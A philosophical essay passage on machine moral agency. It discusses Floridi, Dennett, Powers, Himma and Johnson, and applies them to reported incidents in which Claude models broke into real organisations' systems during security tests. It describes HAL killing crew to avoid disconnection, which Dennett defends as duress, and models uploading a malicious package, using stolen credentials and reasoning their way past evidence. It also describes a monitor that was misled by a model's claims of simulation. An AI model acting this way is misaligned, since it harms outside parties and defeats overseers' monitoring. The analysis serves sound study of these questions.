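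Floridi's formula requires that the function never exceed the tolerance, but a filter that gets its first message wrong has an error rate of 100% at that point. The formula therefore needs to allow for a learning period, as Floridi does for MENACE. He imagines a company selling something like MENACE as the opponent in a computer game, and says that the program would behave unethically if it still lost after enough practice, because customers would win too easily and the game might fail. Neither of Michie's two simulated learners would have met this standard.

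The error rate can also make a useless filter look good. If only 1% of someone's messages are spam, a filter that never removes anything has an error rate of 1%, well within the tolerance. The formula also counts losing a job offer as no worse than receiving an advertisement. A better function could weight errors differently, but people would have to choose the weights. Floridi says that the tolerance also comes from human ethical judgement. The threshold therefore lets people state a moral standard precisely and check whether a machine meets it, but they still have to decide what the standard should be.

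### Whether a moral agent needs intentions

What Floridi calls the intentional objection is that H and W are moral agents only if they mean to do what they do and are aware of doing it. He first replies that this objection assumes privileged access to their minds.

Dennett's observer does not need such access. Suppose H notices the patient's breathing slow after each dose, increases the dose anyway and switches off the alarm. Using the same camera, the observer can ascribe to H a desire for the patient's death, much as juries infer intentions, and can test the ascription by predicting that H will also send away a visiting doctor.

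But intentional states in Dennett's sense would not separate the human being (H) from the machine (W) either, since both are intentional systems if the intentional stance predicts their behavior well. Someone who accepts Dennett's account can therefore require moral agents to have intentional states without excluding machines in general. The requirement would exclude only agents whose behavior the stance does not help to predict, perhaps including the spam filter. Floridi would still count a filter that loses a job offer as a moral agent.

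Floridi also replies that intentions matter only at a second stage, when people ask whether an agent is responsible. He distinguishes responsibility, which means being open to praise or blame, from accountability, which means being the source of a morally good or evil action. He regards small children, search-and-rescue dogs and Oedipus as moral agents without responsibility. Parents correct children who are not yet responsible for what they do, the dogs save lives while treating the search as a game, and Oedipus killed his father despite doing his best to avoid it. Floridi calls it a fallacy to reduce all moral evaluation to deciding who deserves praise or blame.

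The second reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that only a being with intentions can be a source of good or evil, but Dennett does not say this. His requirements concern responsibility, and Floridi agrees that a responsible agent must have the right intentional states. Much of their disagreement is about the term "moral agent", which Dennett reserves for a being that knows enough about human life to answer for its actions.

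A remaining difficulty is that people also use intentions to identify the source of a harm. Suppose that H injects a patient with a drug from a bottle that a pharmacist has deliberately mislabelled, and the patient dies. Both H and the pharmacist contributed to the death, so both seem accountable by Floridi's definition. Most people would say that the pharmacist killed the patient, because of what each of them knew. Floridi could count both as sources and compare them at the second stage. But the first stage would then often produce a long list of accountable agents, including most of the people and programs whose contributions made the harm hard to trace.

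Floridi expects the distinction to let people deal directly with a program instead of having to find a human being to blame for every harm. He suggests monitoring and modifying the program, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup, much as antivirus software already repairs, quarantines or deletes infected files. He also thinks that most of the professional code adopted in 1992 by the Association for Computing Machinery, an organisation of computer scientists, would make sense as part of a program's specification, though not the duty to improve public understanding of computing.

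These measures are sensible, but they do not require calling the program a moral agent. Floridi himself says that re-engineering a harmful program punishes it no more than building higher banks punishes a river. A river can cause a disaster, and people can modify it to prevent another, but it is not a moral agent. The three criteria must therefore distinguish the program from the river.

### Deep Blue's win and HAL's killings

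Dennett (1997) approaches artificial moral agents through blame in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, the published version of his 1996 draft. He considers HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three hibernating crew members after Poole and his colleague Dave discuss disconnecting it. Dave survives and disconnects it.

Dennett starts with a 1981 report in a Philadelphia newspaper that a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan had pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. Machines kill workers every day, and he thinks this accident made the news abroad because people imagined that a robot might have evil intentions. In Anglo-American law, murder requires both causing a death and *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or, in the definition that Dennett quotes, negligence.

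None of these requires emotion. The law does not excuse cold-blooded murderers for feeling nothing, and Dennett thinks Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. He adds that many computer programs already have states of purpose and belief, which are the states the intentional stance ascribes. He asks whether such "skeletal versions" of human beliefs and desires are enough for guilt.

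Dennett argues that Deep Blue, rather than its designers, deserves the credit for beating Kasparov, because Deep Blue found the winning moves. People can congratulate the designers, just as they can congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins, but nobody thinks that the teachers played the game.

Deep Blue could not deserve blame, however, because nothing it can do is a misdeed. It cannot even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and might deserve blame for refusing to. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would need to perceive far more of the world and manage many projects at once. Dennett thinks it would then have to monitor its own thinking for inefficient habits and dead ends, and so become a higher-order intentional system, with beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires.

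Dennett holds that higher-order intentionality is a necessary condition of moral responsibility, and his draft cites his 1976 article for this view. Deep Blue monitors itself a little, since it avoids searching the same sequence of moves twice. But its designers built this in as a fixed policy, and it cannot notice or criticise the principles by which it chooses its moves.

In the chapter, Dennett says more about why a complex system would need higher-order states than about why responsibility requires them. One reason may be that negligence depends on them. A driver who changes lanes without looking is at fault partly because she could have asked herself whether she knew the lane was clear. A system that cannot check whether its own beliefs are well founded may cause as much damage, but it is hard to call it careless.

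HAL seems to satisfy the condition. It reports a suspicion about the mission that it cannot put out of its mind. It also tells Dave that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, which could be sincere or a desperate trick. Dennett sees the capacity for deception, including self-deception, as one of the drawbacks of higher-order intentionality.

Dennett also requires a moral agent to have some understanding of human life, but not much, because people do not excuse a man who fails to see women as people. He expects that in practice a machine could acquire this understanding only by having a body and growing up among human beings. In principle, its makers could copy the understanding from another machine or write it by hand, and Dennett thinks the resulting machine would have the same moral standing.

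If HAL can be guilty, it can also have an excuse. Dennett considers whether it was insane. Its designers may have given it states that shift its attention and priorities, as emotions do in people, and such states could break down. He also considers whether its training amounted to brainwashing. That depends on whether HAL could still think for itself, which for Dennett means that new evidence and good arguments could change its mind.

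Dennett's preferred defence of HAL is duress. Dave planned to disconnect HAL, and HAL was protecting itself. Dennett would tell a jury that the disconnection was assault rather than murder, because Dave removed HAL's memory units without destroying them and someone could have put them back. But HAL may not have known that it could recover. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it, which would have put it in the same dilemma as a human who valued the mission above everything else. The defence works better for Poole's death than for the deaths of the three crew members in hibernation, who could not have disconnected HAL.

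### Accountable or to blame

Floridi answers the question in Dennett's title by saying that HAL is accountable but not responsible, if it meets the conditions for agency. Dennett thinks HAL might be to blame, depending on why it killed. If HAL turned out to have been insane, Dennett would blame it less, but Floridi would hold it just as accountable because it would still be the source of the deaths.

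If an engineer showed that all of HAL's learning followed fixed rules, Floridi could no longer call HAL accountable at the engineer's level of abstraction, but Dennett could still ask whether it had acted in self-defence. Floridi lists isolation as one way to deal with a harmful program, whereas Dennett describes disconnecting HAL as an assault against its will.

Floridi's claim that HAL is not responsible is the weaker part of his verdict. He argues that it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent and points out that nobody scolds an iPhone app, but HAL is very different from an app. Floridi says that an accountable agent is also responsible if it has the right intentional states, and that artificial agents lack a psychological component. But his three criteria leave open whether HAL has one, which was the purpose of a morality without minds. To show that HAL is not responsible,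 he would need a theory of intentional states, and by Dennett's theory HAL has them.

### Reasons, consciousness and freedom

The philosopher Thomas Powers argued in 2013 that a moral agent must act for reasons of its own. On his account, a reason consists of intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and an intention to act, and these states must cause the behaviour. Smith is a moral agent if he swings a weapon at Jones because he wants to kill him, but probably not if he trips and hits Jones, although he may have been careless. Powers applies the same test to machines. A computer might kill Jones because its internal states represent where he is standing and that he is to die, but if an electrical surge causes the same movement, the computer has not acted.

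Powers thinks that future computers could have the internal states that a moral agent needs, which are about things and serve as the agent's own reasons. He distinguishes internal intentional states from external ones, such as sentences and maps. Even a shovel's handle is in a sense about the human hand, because someone designed it to fit one. Powers takes Dennett's reason for describing computers in intentional terms to be merely pragmatic, and says that his own is not.

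Powers's evidence for such states is much like Dennett's. He points out that nobody can observe another person's reasons directly, even with a brain scan. People rely instead on what others say and do. He then asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it, and can think of none. This proves too little, because nobody has such evidence about a thermostat either. His example of the electrical surge suggests a better test: change an internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as the supposed reason would predict. Dennett could welcome this test. He could also object to the word "pragmatic", since he thinks the patterns behind the stance's success are real.

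The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be conscious. He held that acting, choosing freely and deliberating about moral rules all presuppose consciousness, and that it makes no sense to reward or punish something that cannot find anything pleasant or unpleasant. The argument about punishment hardly affects Floridi's position, because he proposes modifying or deleting harmful programs rather than punishing them. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to blame a machine. Dennett's examples do not answer it, because cold-blooded murderers are conscious even if they feel no remorse, and Dennett treats HAL as conscious too.

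Powers rejects the consciousness requirement because a book can have meaningful contents without being conscious. But by his own distinction, the sentences in a book are external intentional states, so the example does not show that anything could have reasons of its own without consciousness. Himma's argument also has a gap. A machine that weighed reasons and changed its mind in response to them would do much of what people call deliberating, and Himma would have to explain what consciousness adds.

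If a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, it might be able to do wrong even though nobody could wrong it. Powers expects computers to be in this position, and thinks Floridi was too quick to dismiss the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient. Powers's objection seems right, because Floridi's only example of such an agent was a god whom nothing can affect, and a computer that feels nothing is a much more ordinary candidate.

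The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argued that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. She uses a traditional account of action with five conditions:

- The agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act.
- The agent does something outwardly.
- The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect on the world.
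- The effect is on a moral patient.

Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first. They lack mental states, and even if we called their internal states mental, these would not include an intending to act that arises from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Johnson explains the difference by John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

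Johnson argues that the designer, the device and the user act together, and that all three deserve moral evaluation. She does not conclude that computers are morally neutral tools. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, the death is not a natural accident, because someone designed the mine to explode under pressure and someone else placed it in the field. Johnson also considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it runs. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but in her view this only means that they have taken a risk with other people's computers.

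Johnson therefore objects to how Floridi and Sanders choose levels of abstraction. They allow any level that serves a purpose, but she thinks a level that separates a machine's behaviour from its designers and users is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. The objection has force because a company could use such a level to hide its own decisions. Floridi can answer that calling a machine accountable does not excuse anyone. Several agents can be sources of the same harm, and people can examine the machine at one level and the company at another.

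Johnson's argument that computers can *never* be moral agents is less convincing. She says that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. This is a reason to suspend judgement, not to rule out the possibility. She also says that a program that learns still learns as its programmers designed it to. Powers makes a point that is a good reply to this, although he uses it for a different purpose. Children develop from genes they did not choose and an upbringing that others gave them, and they still come to have reasons of their own.

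### Models that broke into real systems

A recent case resembles Johnson's example of the program that infects other computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access and instructed to find a piece of secret information on another machine, but a configuration error had left the internet available. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the first explanation. Neither report mentions Floridi or Dennett, so applying their accounts to the incidents is an interpretation, not one of Anthropic's findings.

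Parts of the assessment concern the source of the harm. The configuration error was in a test environment that an outside company had built. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic also regrets training the final version of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, without some exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible. Johnson would emphasise facts like these about designers and users. In its July report, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone.

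The models were also a source of the harm, since no person planned the steps they took to break in. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Someone who records the model's actions but not its weights sees it react to obstacles, work for hours without a human prompt and change its methods after failures. If changing methods counts as changing its rules, Mythos 5 is an agent at this level of abstraction, and accountable in Floridi's sense. It probably is not an agent at a level that includes its fixed weights and everything in its context.

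An observer could also judge the models by a threshold. Anthropic recreated a similar test in simulation and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If the threshold were 5%, both would fail, whatever they believed. But the systems were simulated, so these actions harmed nobody, and in every harmful run the model had indicated that at least part of the situation was fake. The percentages indicate how much real harm the models would cause only if they would act similarly on real systems, so it is hard to assess the models without considering their beliefs.

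In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had falsely believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

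Three of the incidents differ in what the models took to be real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it later recognised a real company. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence from that incident piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

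Under Dennett's method, we can test a supposed belief by checking what else it predicts. If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed that the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have changed its actions. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with such evidence added. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model attacked about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package as originally planned only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

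Given these results, the model might be better described as wanting to finish its task and willing to stop only if it was certain that the harm was real. The results fit neither a firm belief that everything was simulated nor complete indifference. Anthropic also looked for unstated doubts in the model's internal activity, but considered what it found only weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

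Dennett's conditions of responsibility do not clearly settle whether Mythos 5 is responsible either. A person who suspects that an attack might harm real people and carries on without checking is reckless or negligent, and negligence can count as a guilty state of mind. But Dennett also says that being impervious to experiences that ought to influence us is a sign of diminished capacity, which is an excuse. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems were within the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. If a reminder lost its influence on a person that quickly, we might suspect that the person's ability to respond to reasons was impaired.

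The research model came closer to what Dennett requires. When the investigators asked whether it had judged the evidence unfairly, it always conceded at least part of the point, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real. This looks like a belief about its own beliefs, although a model can also make such an admission because the question invites it. Its decision to stop was unreliable. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

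Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software suggest that leaving a model's stated beliefs out of a judgement about harm helps in some cases and hurts in others. One language model used as a monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, because the claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as permissible. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them. For the research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the actions, and it would have caught the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm.
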